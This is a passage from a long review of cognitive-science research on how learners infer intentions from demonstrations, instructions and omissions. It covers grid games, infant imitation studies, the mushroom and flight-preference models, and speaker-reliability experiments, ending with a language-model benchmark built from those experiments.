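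This time, adding the teaching bonus also improved the fit for the Do group, with a chi-squared value of 174.27 when about 117 would be expected by chance. The improvement was much larger for the Show group (1,328.24, against 123 expected by chance), so the two groups still differed clearly. Some Do participants may have just liked trying the jumpers, and the teaching bonus could have improved the fit to their behavior even if they weren't teaching.

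The researchers then showed the recorded games to 320 new people. Each watched one partner play 16 rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Show demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.31. Telling observers that the partner was trying to show them the answer had no detectable effect (p = .90). Neither the type of demonstration nor what observers were told affected their confidence.

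### Does it help to know that it is a lesson?

In both games, the demonstrator's effort to teach helped observers far more than being told about it did. This fits the theory, in which a communicative demonstrator plans for a literal learner, so a good demonstration should work on someone who takes it at face value. Ho and colleagues checked this for the coloured tiles by showing the human walks to simulated observers. A literal observer, a pragmatic one and one who was unsure whether the person was teaching all learned more from the Show walks. So did the literal learners in Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper, which were standard inverse reinforcement learning programs.

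The comparison is a little unfair to the observer, though. The Show condition changed the whole demonstration, while the observer's condition changed only a line or so of instructions. People who are paid to watch a "partner" may assume that the partner is trying to help even if nobody says so, and people who are told may not act on it. So the experiments measure how much it helps to be told that a demonstration is a lesson, which could be less than the benefit of reasoning as an L1 instead of an L0.

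Ho and colleagues also point out that the jumper game had only two possible answers, compared with eight reward functions in the tile game, and that the difference between Do and Show may have left little room for other effects. The null result is also compatible with the small benefit in the tile game, because its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly 0.81 to 1.20 times the odds, includes 1.14. The instruction could have a small benefit in both games, but not one as large as that of the Show demonstrations.

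Both games also made teaching unusually easy to define. The demonstrators had practised in these tiny worlds, knew every possible answer, and knew exactly what the partner needed to find out. They never met the partner or saw any reaction from them. In the tile game, the researchers eventually paid Show participants as though the partner had done as well as possible. Someone demonstrating a task at home or at work has to decide whether to teach at all, which parts to teach, and what the learner already knows. The experiments provide little evidence about how well people do that, or how often they try.

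### Three studies of children

Researchers can better isolate the learner's contribution by keeping the demonstration the same and changing only the signs that it is meant for the learner. Developmental psychologists had done this in the three studies introduced earlier, with the head-operated light, the magnetic block and the upturned flower pot. Ho and colleagues applied their model to the published results.

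In the experiment with the light, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, an adult greeted some infants by looking at them, calling their name and making sure they were paying attention, then touched the light with the head. With other infants, the adult did not interact and waited for a colleague to signal that the child was watching. Infants who were greeted copied the head action more if the adult's hands had been free than if the adult had been clutching the blanket. Among infants who were not greeted, the researchers detected no difference. This matches the model's predictions described earlier.

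After showing children the magnetic block, Butler and Markman gave them similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "watch this" explored these blocks for longer, and tried more often to pick up clips with them, than children who had seen the accidental or silent version. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern, and the model does not explain the age difference.

In their flower pot study, Hernik and Csibra measured how long infants looked at an outcome, since infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. If an adult had addressed them while showing that the pot peeled bananas, infants later looked longer when a banana under the pot was still unpeeled, and they kept doing so over repeated tests. If the adult hadn't addressed them, they looked longer only at first. If the adult had addressed them but the pot had done nothing to the banana, the researchers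 detected no difference in looking time.

For that last case, the model predicts slightly more surprise when the banana stays unpeeled, because an adult who keeps using the pot presumably expects it to do something. More than half of the infants looked longer at this outcome, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These fits show that the model can produce the results, including some that are hard to explain by saying that children simply learn more when an adult talks to them. One example is the apparent drop in copying after a greeting when the adult's hands were full. Ho and colleagues also varied the model's settings for the studies and generally found the same overall pattern.

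However, the researchers already knew the results when they chose which goals, causes and starting beliefs to give the simulated child. They also assumed that children read the demonstration literally without a greeting and pragmatically with one. The model therefore explains what a pragmatic child would conclude, but not why hearing "watch this" would make a child pragmatic. It matches the direction of the effects, but their sizes are hard to compare because a probability that blocks are magnetic doesn't translate into a number of seconds spent playing with them.

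There are also simpler explanations. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) revisited an earlier version of the experiment with the light. When they changed how eye-catching the adult's surroundings were, the results were the opposite of what we would expect if infants were judging whether the adult had a good reason to use their head. They concluded that distraction was a better explanation. This is a problem for the literal observer on which the model rests, at least at that age. The study doesn't directly address the later finding that the adult's hands mattered only after a greeting.

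*Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* offers another alternative, in which infants have separate ways of interpreting practical and communicative actions. Eye contact or a special tone of voice can trigger the communicative interpretation without the infant reasoning about anyone's mind. Such an infant would also learn more after a greeting. The three studies varied these same cues, so they can't show whether the children were working through the steps in Ho and colleagues' equations.

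In word learning, the inference seems to depend on intention. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports six experiments in which listeners drew very similar conclusions from words and from acts such as looking and pointing, and took account of what the speaker knew. The inference disappeared when the movements before the words were not part of an intentional message.

### Recognising a message without a greeting

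An adult who says "watch this" tells the learner that a message is coming. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how people recognise a message without such help. They proposed that a movement looks communicative when observers can quickly tell that it has no practical purpose.

Participants watched a moving dot that stood for a person walking, and judged whether the person was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The more a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed, with a correlation of 0.80 in the original study and 0.87 in a repeat. Repeating a movement also raised the ratings. When the researchers added barriers that gave the walker a practical reason to follow the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale.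 The same kind of reasoning applies in the experiment with the light, where full hands explain why an adult would use their head.

The researchers then filmed a woman making everyday movements such as wiping her hands, with her eyes out of view. In some versions she made the movement in an odd position and repeated it three times. Viewers in the United States inferred that someone else was in the room with her on 95 per cent of trials with these versions, and the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, did so on 79 per cent. Both groups usually thought she was alone when she moved normally. When viewers had to choose which of two videos was communicative, the Tsimane' picked the out-of-place movement 56 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for viewers in the United States. Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently.

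In these studies a movement is either practical or communicative, a simplification that Royka and colleagues acknowledge. Demonstrations are usually both. Gong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Communicating through Acting* (2025), found that a visible practical goal can make an action look more like a message. In a laboratory, thirty students watched one-second videos of actions such as drinking from a mug and rated how communicative each one was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.23 when the actress held the object, 5.29 when she made the same movement with the object untouched on the table, and 3.87 when she made it with no object in sight.

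The empty table did not score highest, as it should have if people looked only for a lack of practical purpose. Without the object, viewers identified the movement correctly only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the object was on the table. They seem most ready to see a message when they can tell what an action is for and can see that it isn't achieving that purpose. This supports Ho and colleagues' idea that people build the communicative reading on the practical one, but only indirectly, because the actress never completed the task in an exaggerated way, as a teacher tying a shoe does.

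### Messages left in objects

People can also communicate through objects they leave behind. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) gives the examples of a hat that reserves a chair, an ironing board in a parking space, and a rope a few inches above a lawn. Anyone can step over the rope, but such objects work because people infer that somebody put them there on purpose to tell others to keep away, as Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) explain in a review of this research. The owner of the lawn is doing much the same as the person who keeps to the pavement in front of the robot, but doesn't have to be there.

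*People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) reports that people in the United States and among the Tsimane' could infer what an object was placed to communicate without an existing convention, and that a computational model quantitatively predicted their inferences. An earlier report, *Inferring the social meaning of objects with intuitive physics*, says that people do this by considering how much an object inconveniences others, and that they remember its meaning after seeing it once. Someone who has already learned that a rope means "keep off the grass" could then comply by recalling that meaning, without thinking about whoever tied it. Correct behaviour is therefore weak evidence of pragmatic reasoning unless the message is new to the person receiving it.

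*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) tested both the sender and the receiver with newly designed rooms. Sixty people acted as designers and placed identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze to help a user work out which door each key opened. Fifty others saw the rooms and rated how strongly they agreed that a given key opened a given door. In the researchers' model, a literal designer chooses trays that keep the user's walk short. A pragmatic designer also considers what a literal user, who expects keys to open nearby doors, would infer from each tray.

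The pragmatic model predicted what designers did far better than the literal model, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.32. For users, the improvement was small, from 0.91 to 0.95, and the confidence intervals overlap. The grid games showed a similar imbalance, although here the correlations measure how closely a model matches people's choices and judgements, not how much users learned.

The users' extra reasoning shows up mainly in ambiguous rooms. In one, the key lay on a tray equally far from two doors, so the literal user gave each door a probability of one half. People favoured door 2, as did the pragmatic model, because a helpful designer with a key to door 1 would have used one of the trays on the left. The empty trays were informative, just as the untrodden grass was for the robot. The apparent average benefit of pragmatic reading must therefore depend on how many ambiguous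 cases the researchers include, in the grid games as well.

Ying and colleagues tuned each model's settings to the same data on which they reported its fit, which probably inflates the correlations somewhat. They also showed users only the most common placement for each room, so users saw few of the odd or careless designs that people meet in real buildings.

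## What does an instruction reveal about what the speaker wants?

People who want help usually say what they want done, rather than putting on a demonstration or leaving keys on trays. An instruction like "Take the spotted red one" names an action without giving a reason, but the speaker chose both the action and the words because of what they want. A listener who knows how people choose instructions can therefore infer the preference and act on it later when the speaker isn't there.

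The speaker in the basic rational speech acts model only tries to make the listener's beliefs accurate, so it doesn't fit instructions well. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) give the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wanted to reduce the friend's uncertainty about the world could just as well mention a passing cloud as an oncoming car. The friend's next action is what matters, so Sumers and colleagues score an utterance by the reward the listener goes on to earn.

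### Speaking for the listener's next choice

They compare S1, the speaker in the basic model, with two other speakers. An action-oriented speaker decides what the listener should do and picks the words most likely to get the listener to do it, such as "Cross after that car passes!" A combined speaker leaves the decision to the listener and picks words that lead to good decisions on average, such as "Look both ways!", which will also be useful at the next junction.

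The usual laboratory games can't distinguish these three speakers. If one object is right and all the others are equally wrong, giving the listener an accurate belief is equivalent to getting them to choose well. In a simulation of such a game, all three speakers behaved identically. They behave differently when each option has its own value.

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues put the combined speaker into a game about mushrooms. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. The nine kinds of mushroom therefore range from spotted green (3 points) to striped blue (−3). A guide who knows these values sends one message to a tourist who doesn't, and the tourist picks one mushroom from a patch of three. The present utility of a message is the number of points that the tourist can expect from this patch:

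$$U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s, w) = \sum_{a \in s} \pi_{L_0}(a \mid u, s)\, R(a, w)$$

Here u is the message, s is now the patch, w is the set of feature values, and R(a, w) is the value of mushroom a. The policy, π, gives the probability that a literal listener picks each mushroom after hearing the message. The future utility is the same quantity averaged over all the patches that the tourist might come to later:

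$$U_{\text{future}}(u \mid w) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\; U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s', w)$$

The guide then mixes the two:

$$U_{S_1}(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

H is the horizon, the number of choices the guide expects the tourist to make using the message, including the current one. The visible patch has all the weight when H = 1 and a quarter of it when H = 4, and its weight approaches zero as H grows.

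### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction in this game names one of the nine kinds of mushroom. The literal listener takes that kind if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The literal listener accepts this value, treats every other feature as worth zero on average, and usually takes the mushroom that then looks best.

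Suppose that the patch holds a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). With the settings that Sumers and colleagues use for the listener, the formulas give these utilities:

| Message | H = 1 | H = 3 | H = 10 | Future utility alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
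| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 0.74 | 1.12 | 1.28 |

For this patch alone, the instruction to take the spotted red mushroom is best because it leads the listener to the best mushroom. But spotted red mushrooms appear in only a third of all patches, and the instruction is no help in the rest. Even "take the spotted green mushroom", the best instruction for the long run, has a future utility of 0.75. "Green is +2" is useless here because nothing in the patch is green, but about three patches in four contain something green. "Blue is −2" is a compromise that helps a little now and more later. As the horizon lengthened, the guide in Sumers and colleagues' simulation switched from the spotted red instruction to "Blue is −2" and then to "Green is +2".

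The advantage of instructions over descriptions also depends on patch size. With three mushrooms, one feature is often enough to single out the best, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at H = 1. In bigger patches, one feature is enough less often, and instructions have a clearer advantage at short horizons. In an earlier paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated speakers with patches of three gave only descriptions once the horizon was longer than 2.

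### Inferring the horizon along with the preference

A pragmatic listener runs this speaker model backwards to find the feature values that would have made the message a good choice. Since the listener rarely knows how far ahead the speaker was looking, Sumers and colleagues let it consider several horizons at once:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_{H} P_{S_1}(u \mid w, s, H)\, P(H)\, P(w)$$

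The type of message helps a listener infer the speaker's horizon. Speakers with short horizons tend to give instructions, so the listener should treat an instruction mainly as evidence about the mushrooms in view. A description suggests a longer horizon and supports broader conclusions. For instance, a listener who hears "green is +2" also infers that spots, stripes and solid colour are probably each worth less than 2 points in either direction, because otherwise the speaker would have had good reason to mention them. Inferring the horizon also helps the listener avoid reading too much into a remark about a single patch.

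Sumers and colleagues tested the model on people. They recruited 119 participants online to act as guides and kept data from the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 messages. The guides could see the tourist's first patch and knew that the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more alone, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4 patches. They chose an instruction or a description from menus and never learned how well the tourist did.

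Guides mostly gave instructions at a horizon of H = 1 and descriptions at longer horizons, as the model predicts, and 93 of the 99 guides used both. The researchers then passed every message to simulated listeners and calculated each listener's expected score, averaged across all 84 possible patches. A listener who picked at random would score 0, and one who knew every feature's value would score 1.75. In a second test, the listeners made 25 choices and learned from the results as well as from the message. The researchers measured regret, the number of points a listener lost compared with always choosing the best mushroom. A listener with no message lost 12.14 points.

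| Listener | Average future reward | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Surprisingly, a listener who infers the horizon does slightly better than one who knows it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to guides not following the theory exactly. A guide whose tourist will visit four patches may still talk about the first one, and a listener who infers the horizon can detect this. But the difference is tiny, and the order is reversed for regret, so it is safer to conclude that not knowing the horizon hurts the listener very little. The researchers chose the speaker's rationality parameter to suit these same messages, but this doesn't explain the advantage over literal listening, because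 both listeners earned at least 0.85 at every setting from 1 to 10.

Nearly all of the benefit came from instructions. Compared with literal listening, inferring the horizon raised average future reward by 0.42 points for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. On these figures, a listener who interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, higher than any listener in the table.

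The literal listener also makes unusually little use of an instruction, picking at random when the mushroom it names is missing. A tourist who was told to take the spotted green mushroom and couldn't find one would surely look for another green one first. A listener could do this by treating the instruction as evidence of what the guide likes, as in inverse planning, without considering what else the guide might have said. The experiment didn't include such a listener, so we can't tell how much of the 0.42 depends on pragmatic reasoning.

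Always following instructions literally can also lead a learner to choose badly. In 57 per cent of the instructions, the guide named a mushroom that wasn't the best kind overall, often because the best kind wasn't in the patch. In the regret test, the literal learner kept taking the named kind whenever it appeared, even after experience had shown that another kind was probably worth more.

### True descriptions and useful exaggerations

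Descriptions did worse under the pragmatic reading because speakers in the model exaggerate. "Spotted is +2" is false, but its utility in the patch above is 0.99 at H = 1, compared with 0.82 for the true "spotted is +1". The literal listener makes fewer mistakes when one option looks much better than the others, so a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward has a reason to exaggerate.

In the 2021 simulations, a combined speaker who considered only the patch in view told the truth 36 per cent of the time. On that patch, the listener earned 1.28 points, against 0.54 with a speaker who cared only about accurate beliefs. But across all patches, the listener earned slightly less from the exaggerations than from the truth (0.52 against 0.54). The combined speaker became more truthful when considering a larger set of possible choices.

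The human guides almost always gave true values, even where an exaggeration would have helped the tourist more. A pragmatic listener who hears "spotted is +1" from such a guide and suspects that the real value is +2 would usually be wrong. The eight attention checks, in which guides had to give a feature's true value, may have encouraged honesty, but later experiments also found that people care about truth for its own sake. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) models a speaker who wants the listener to hold accurate beliefs and make good choices. Participants pursued both aims, and traded one off against the other when they conflicted. A model of human instructors should probably include both. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts* (2024) uses the same kind of game to measure how language models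 trade honesty against helpfulness.

### "The JetBlue flight"

In the mushroom game, an instruction only picks out an action. Real instructions also describe the thing they pick out, and the choice of description is informative. Lin and colleagues imagine a customer who looks at a few flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight," naming the airline. The flight is expensive, but the customer could have called it "the expensive flight" and didn't. The airline is therefore probably what matters, and the customer may still prefer to pay less when other things are equal. An assistant who considered only which flight the customer chose might instead conclude that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights.

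Lin and colleagues' model of the speaker has two parts:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

θ (theta) stands for the customer's eight preference weights and M for the set of flights on offer. In the action part, the speaker finds a flight that suits their preferences and chooses words that would lead a listener to book it. In the reward part, the speaker describes their preferences without regard to the flights on offer. Here α measures how nearsighted the speaker is, and has nothing to do with rationality.

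Suppose that a customer cares either only about flying JetBlue or only about flying expensively, that both are equally likely, and that "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify the same flight. If the customer only wants to get the booking made (α = 1), either phrase works equally well, so an assistant who hears "JetBlue" still considers the two preferences equally likely. If the customer only describes preferences (α = 0), the assistant can be certain that the airline is what matters. At α = 0.5, the setting that Lin and colleagues use, a customer who cares about JetBlue says "JetBlue" with probability 3/4, and one who cares about flying expensively says it with probability 1/4. The assistant who hears "JetBlue" should then assign a probability of 3/4 to the airline being what matters.

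The parameter α plays much the same role as 1/H in the mushroom game, so 0.5 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 2. But the guide in the mushroom game looks for one message that serves both purposes, while Lin and colleagues' speaker in effect picks one purpose at random. Their speaker also has no incentive to exaggerate, because the reward part describes preferences as they are.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset called FlightPref, with 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Pairs of online workers played a customer with assigned preferences and an assistant who had to learn them over six rounds, each with three new flights. Booking the right flight earned 25 points, booking the wrong one lost 100 and asking for help lost 20, so the customer had good reason to give information that would help in later rounds. Many utterances, such as "one stop that is short," both identified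 a flight and revealed something about the customer's general preferences.

The researchers then tested how often a model that had read a customer's messages could pick that customer's favourite from three new flights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence the model uses | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| Only how the words describe preferences | 57.8% |
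| Both | 59.1% |

Lin and colleagues report that their full model scores 59.1, against 52.8 for a model that uses only the flight. This is a gain of 6.3 percentage points, or 12 per cent in relative terms. The full model beats a model that uses only the wording by just 1.3 points, so most of the improvement comes from how customers phrase their requests. The chosen flights become more useful as a conversation goes on, because customers tend to keep mentioning their favourite features, while each new choice provides evidence about all eight features.

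Another comparison measures the effect of pragmatic reasoning more directly. Two variants of the model inferred preferences from the words alone, without calculating how likely a customer with given preferences would be to choose those words over others. They scored 53.6 and 52.7 per cent, five or six points below the model that included this calculation.

The absolute scores are modest. A model that knew three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2 per cent. The test also used the 91 games in which the human pairs had scored highest, so the messages were probably clearer than usual. The pragmatic listener could still improve, since a model that could always tell whether to rely on the flight or on the wording for a given message would reach 62.9 per cent. The listener who infers the horizon makes a similar judgement about mushrooms.

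### Inferring preferences with newer language models

These systems date from 2022, and Lin and colleagues had to train their speaker model on a small set of sentences. Researchers can now use a large language model for parts of this work. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used one to turn FlightPref descriptions into lists of the features that mattered to the customer. *Where and What* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the user. For each item that a system might recommend, it calculates a ratio between the hypothesis that the user likes the item and the hypothesis that they don't. This is still Bayesian inference about a speaker, but the language model replaces the short list of possible utterances that the earlier work needed.

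Other recent methods collect more information from people instead of inferring it. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model writes a reward function in code from a preference the user has stated. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people compare examples of behaviour and give their reasons, because an instruction such as "pick up the cup" doesn't fully specify what the person giving it wants.

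An assistant can make a good recommendation without understanding the user, because different preferences can favour the same flight. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore examines three things separately in a flight recommendation task: the language model's recommendation, the probability it gives each option, and its beliefs about the user's preferences.

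If a user doesn't say how to weigh price against quality and the assistant doesn't infer it, the assistant applies its own trade-off. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real hotels in New York. The average price of the rooms they chose ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. More capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't converge on the same trade-off.

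Instructions also vary more than the mushroom game allows. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) examines how people word requests for a task they have seen performed, as a basis for testing robots that turn language and camera images into movement. Some people state the action, some state the physical result they want, and some state an intention or preference from which the listener has to work out the result. Stating the action is close to an instruction, and stating an intention or preference is close to a description. Stating a result, such as a cup on a shelf, is in between because it leaves the method open but still concerns one occasion.

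### Showing compared with telling

An instruction in the mushroom game, like a demonstration, gives the listener one example of a good choice and leaves them to infer the rule. A description states part of the rule, so one would expect descriptions to work better than demonstrations when the rule is hard to guess from examples.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, tested this with 208 pairs of people who completed a game about collecting coloured shapes. The teacher could see which shapes gained a point and which lost one. The learner couldn't, but only the shapes the learner collected counted towards the score. Between rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. The scoring rule could depend on one feature ("blue is good") or on a more complicated combination, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

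Telling worked better than demonstrating overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. In the researchers' statistical model, language multiplied a learner's odds of judging a shape correctly by about 1.2 for the simplest rule and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, a reasonable mistake when a few examples fit both.

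In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colours and shapes from some teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. Those teaching by chat had to use messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. Language had been better at conveying complex rules because both people had words for the features that mattered. An earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), found another weakness in chat teaching. Many teachers mentioned the most valuable objects right away ("pink circles") but took a long time to add that triangles were worthless, or never did.

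Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score, and the rate was much the same whether or not the teacher could see the features. Most of these teachers taught by playing well, as a literal demonstrator would, whereas the people in Ho and colleagues' tile game gave up points to make their meaning clearer. The teachers had only eight seconds to act, and in this game collecting the good objects already taught the learner a fair amount. Teachers found the more complicated rule easy to demonstrate, but their learners found the task hard.

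Both people in these games already spoke a common language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tested what happens without one by training pairs of neural networks from scratch on a version of the mushroom problem. One network taught the other, either with ten arbitrary symbols whose meanings the pair had to develop in training or with two examples of good choices. With three colours and three shapes, the examples worked better in new situations, because the invented language was too closely fitted to the training cases. With four or more of each, the language worked better. The number of possible examples grows very quickly as features are added, while the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good", grows slowly. Even here, choosing examples with the learner in mind worked better than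 picking them at random.

Showing works better than telling when the learner only has to remember what to do. In *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, people recalled 62 per cent of a series of actions and objects after watching a demonstration and 48 per cent after verbal instructions. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reviews similar findings in children and adults, including studies in which a silent video worked better than speech. Learners in these studies repeat the steps straight away and have no rule to work out, so the horizon is about as short as it can be.

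## When does leaving something out of an instruction carry meaning?

The customer who asked for "the JetBlue flight" left out the price, but the assistant didn't need it to book the right flight. Other instructions omit a detail that the listener does need, such as a colour or a number. The omission carries meaning when the speaker would probably have said more if the detail had been anything else. Suppose a builder has just stacked some blue blocks and is then told to "stack two blocks" to the left of them. Most people in the builder's place would use blue again.

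### Filling in the missing colour

Suppose that the blocks are either blue or red, and that the builder starts with a probability of 0.8 that the new stack should match the last one. The speaker can remove the uncertainty by naming the colour, but this takes some effort. Let this effort halve the weight of the longer instruction in the speaker's formula, and let α = 1.

A literal listener who hears "stack two blocks" learns nothing about the colour, so the probability of blue stays at its prior of 0.80. A speaker who wants blue gives the short instruction a weight of 0.8 and "stack two blue blocks" a weight of 1 × 0.5, so they omit the colour with probability 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. A speaker who wants red gives the short instruction a weight of 0.2, because it would probably lead the listener to use blue. They omit the colour with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The pragmatic listener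 multiplies these probabilities by the priors, which gives 0.8 × 0.62 for blue and 0.2 × 0.29 for red. Normalising these products gives blue a probability of about 0.90.

The rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is the implicature. It depends on how easily the speaker could have named the colour, and on whether the colour influenced the speaker's decision to leave it out.

| Speaker | Chance of omitting "blue" | Chance of omitting "red" | Listener's probability for blue |
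|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the colour is free | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Naming it halves the weight | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Naming it cuts the weight to a tenth | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Omits colours carelessly | the same for both | the same for both | 0.80 |

A careless speaker is as likely to drop the word "red" as the word "blue", so the omission isn't evidence for either color. The builder should still use blue, but only because blocks in a stack are usually the same color.

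Most of the builder's confidence comes from that prior expectation. If the builder had started with even odds, a speaker would omit either colour equally often, and the omission would convey nothing. By contrast, "some" shifts a listener towards "not all" even from even odds. An omission can only strengthen an expectation that the speaker and listener already share. The effect is larger when there are many alternatives, because a listener is then less likely to take the short instruction to mean any particular one of them. With four other colours sharing the remaining 0.2 equally, the probability of blue rises to about 0.96.

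### Speakers who can't easily say more

If a speaker barely knows the builder's language, naming a colour could take a lot of effort, and a speaker who doesn't know the word can't name it at all. A listener should conclude less from what such speakers leave out.

Evidence suggests that people make this allowance. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review several experiments, including one by Fairchild and Papafragou in which native English speakers rated how much sense a person's written sentences made. Participants gave higher ratings to true but oddly weak sentences, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", when a short biography presented the writer as a non-native speaker. In another experiment, the biographies said that both writers had moved from China, and participants were lenient only towards the one described as having a strong accent. Their leniency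 therefore seems to have depended on how well they thought the person spoke English, rather than on where the person came from.

Ratings of how much sense a sentence makes show only indirectly why people think a speaker said so little. Fairchild and colleagues later asked participants for the reason. In their study, a person who had looked in a refrigerator said "there are bananas and apples" but didn't mention the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability, rather than unwillingness, about twice as often for non-native speakers as for native speakers.

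People also stop drawing conclusions from a speaker's choice of words when the speaker seems to choose badly. On hearing "pick up the tall cup", listeners normally look sooner at the tall cup if there is a short one nearby, because the word "tall" would otherwise be unnecessary. Grodner and Sedivy found no sign of this effect when they told listeners that the speaker had an impairment that affects language and the speaker also mislabelled objects. According to Wu and Cai, a later study obtained the same result from the speaker's behaviour alone.

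Listeners can also work out which of two speakers tends to leave things out. In experiments by Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus, when there were two cakes, one speaker said "click on the big cake" and the other said "click on the cake". Participants then expected the second speaker to be uninformative in new instructions too, including ones with different adjectives. In *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) compared messages attributed to children with messages attributed to adults and found that beliefs about how well a speaker reasons have a similar effect.

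### How feedback cancels the inference

Feedback can cancel an implicature even when the speaker never takes it back. Suppose the builder uses blue and then learns that the speaker wanted red. The speaker did want two blocks in a stack, so the literal content of the instruction was correct and only the inference about colour was wrong. If this keeps happening, the builder should stop drawing inferences from this speaker's omissions but keep trusting what the speaker says.

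The builder can quickly learn whether the speaker is careful. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be careful, with a cost factor of 0.5, or careless, leaving out half of all colours at random. The builder starts by giving blue a probability of 0.85. If an omission turns out to have meant red, the probability that the speaker is careless rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and three such surprises in a row raise it to 0.84. An omission that turns out to have meant blue lowers it only from 0.50 to 0.45, so one surprise outweighs two confirmations.

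In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026), 80 people in Britain built coloured structures on a grid from written instructions, which they thought two earlier participants had written. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, of which eight were complete and twelve left out either the colour or the height of a part. The missing detail always matched the part described just before when the speaker was pragmatic, but only four times out of twelve when the speaker was literal. After every structure, builders rated their confidence and saw what the speaker had wanted.

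Mayn kept those four matches because of a pilot in which the literal speaker's omissions never matched. Some people in that pilot decided that the speaker was being uncooperative rather than careless.

As the game went on, builders became less confident about the literal speaker's incomplete instructions and more confident about the pragmatic speaker's. They were equally confident in both speakers' complete instructions, so they had evidently learned that the literal speaker's omissions were unreliable without losing trust in that speaker's explicit words. Some of this carried over to the next speaker, as builders who had started with the literal speaker were more doubtful of the pragmatic one.

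In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had found much the same with 96 people playing a simpler game like Frank and Goodman's. Their confidence in ambiguous messages fell with a literal speaker and rose with a pragmatic one, while their responses to unambiguous messages showed neither effect.

What people built changed much less than their confidence. In Mayn's study, they deliberately tried a different colour or height on only about 6 per cent of the incomplete instructions. The literal speaker's missing colour matched the previous one a third of the time, and the other two thirds were spread over four colours, so the matching colour was still the best single guess. A missing height that didn't match was always one block more or one block less, so guessing a different height was more likely to be right than guessing a different colour, and builders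 did guess heights more often. Builders can therefore cancel the inference without choosing a different block, in which case the change shows only in how sure they are or whether they ask.

### Build What I Mean

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) turned Mayn's game into Build What I Mean, a test for language models. They renamed the speakers Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa and kept the same mixture of complete and incomplete instructions. The models gave each block's colour and coordinates in text, and saw the correct structure after every attempt.

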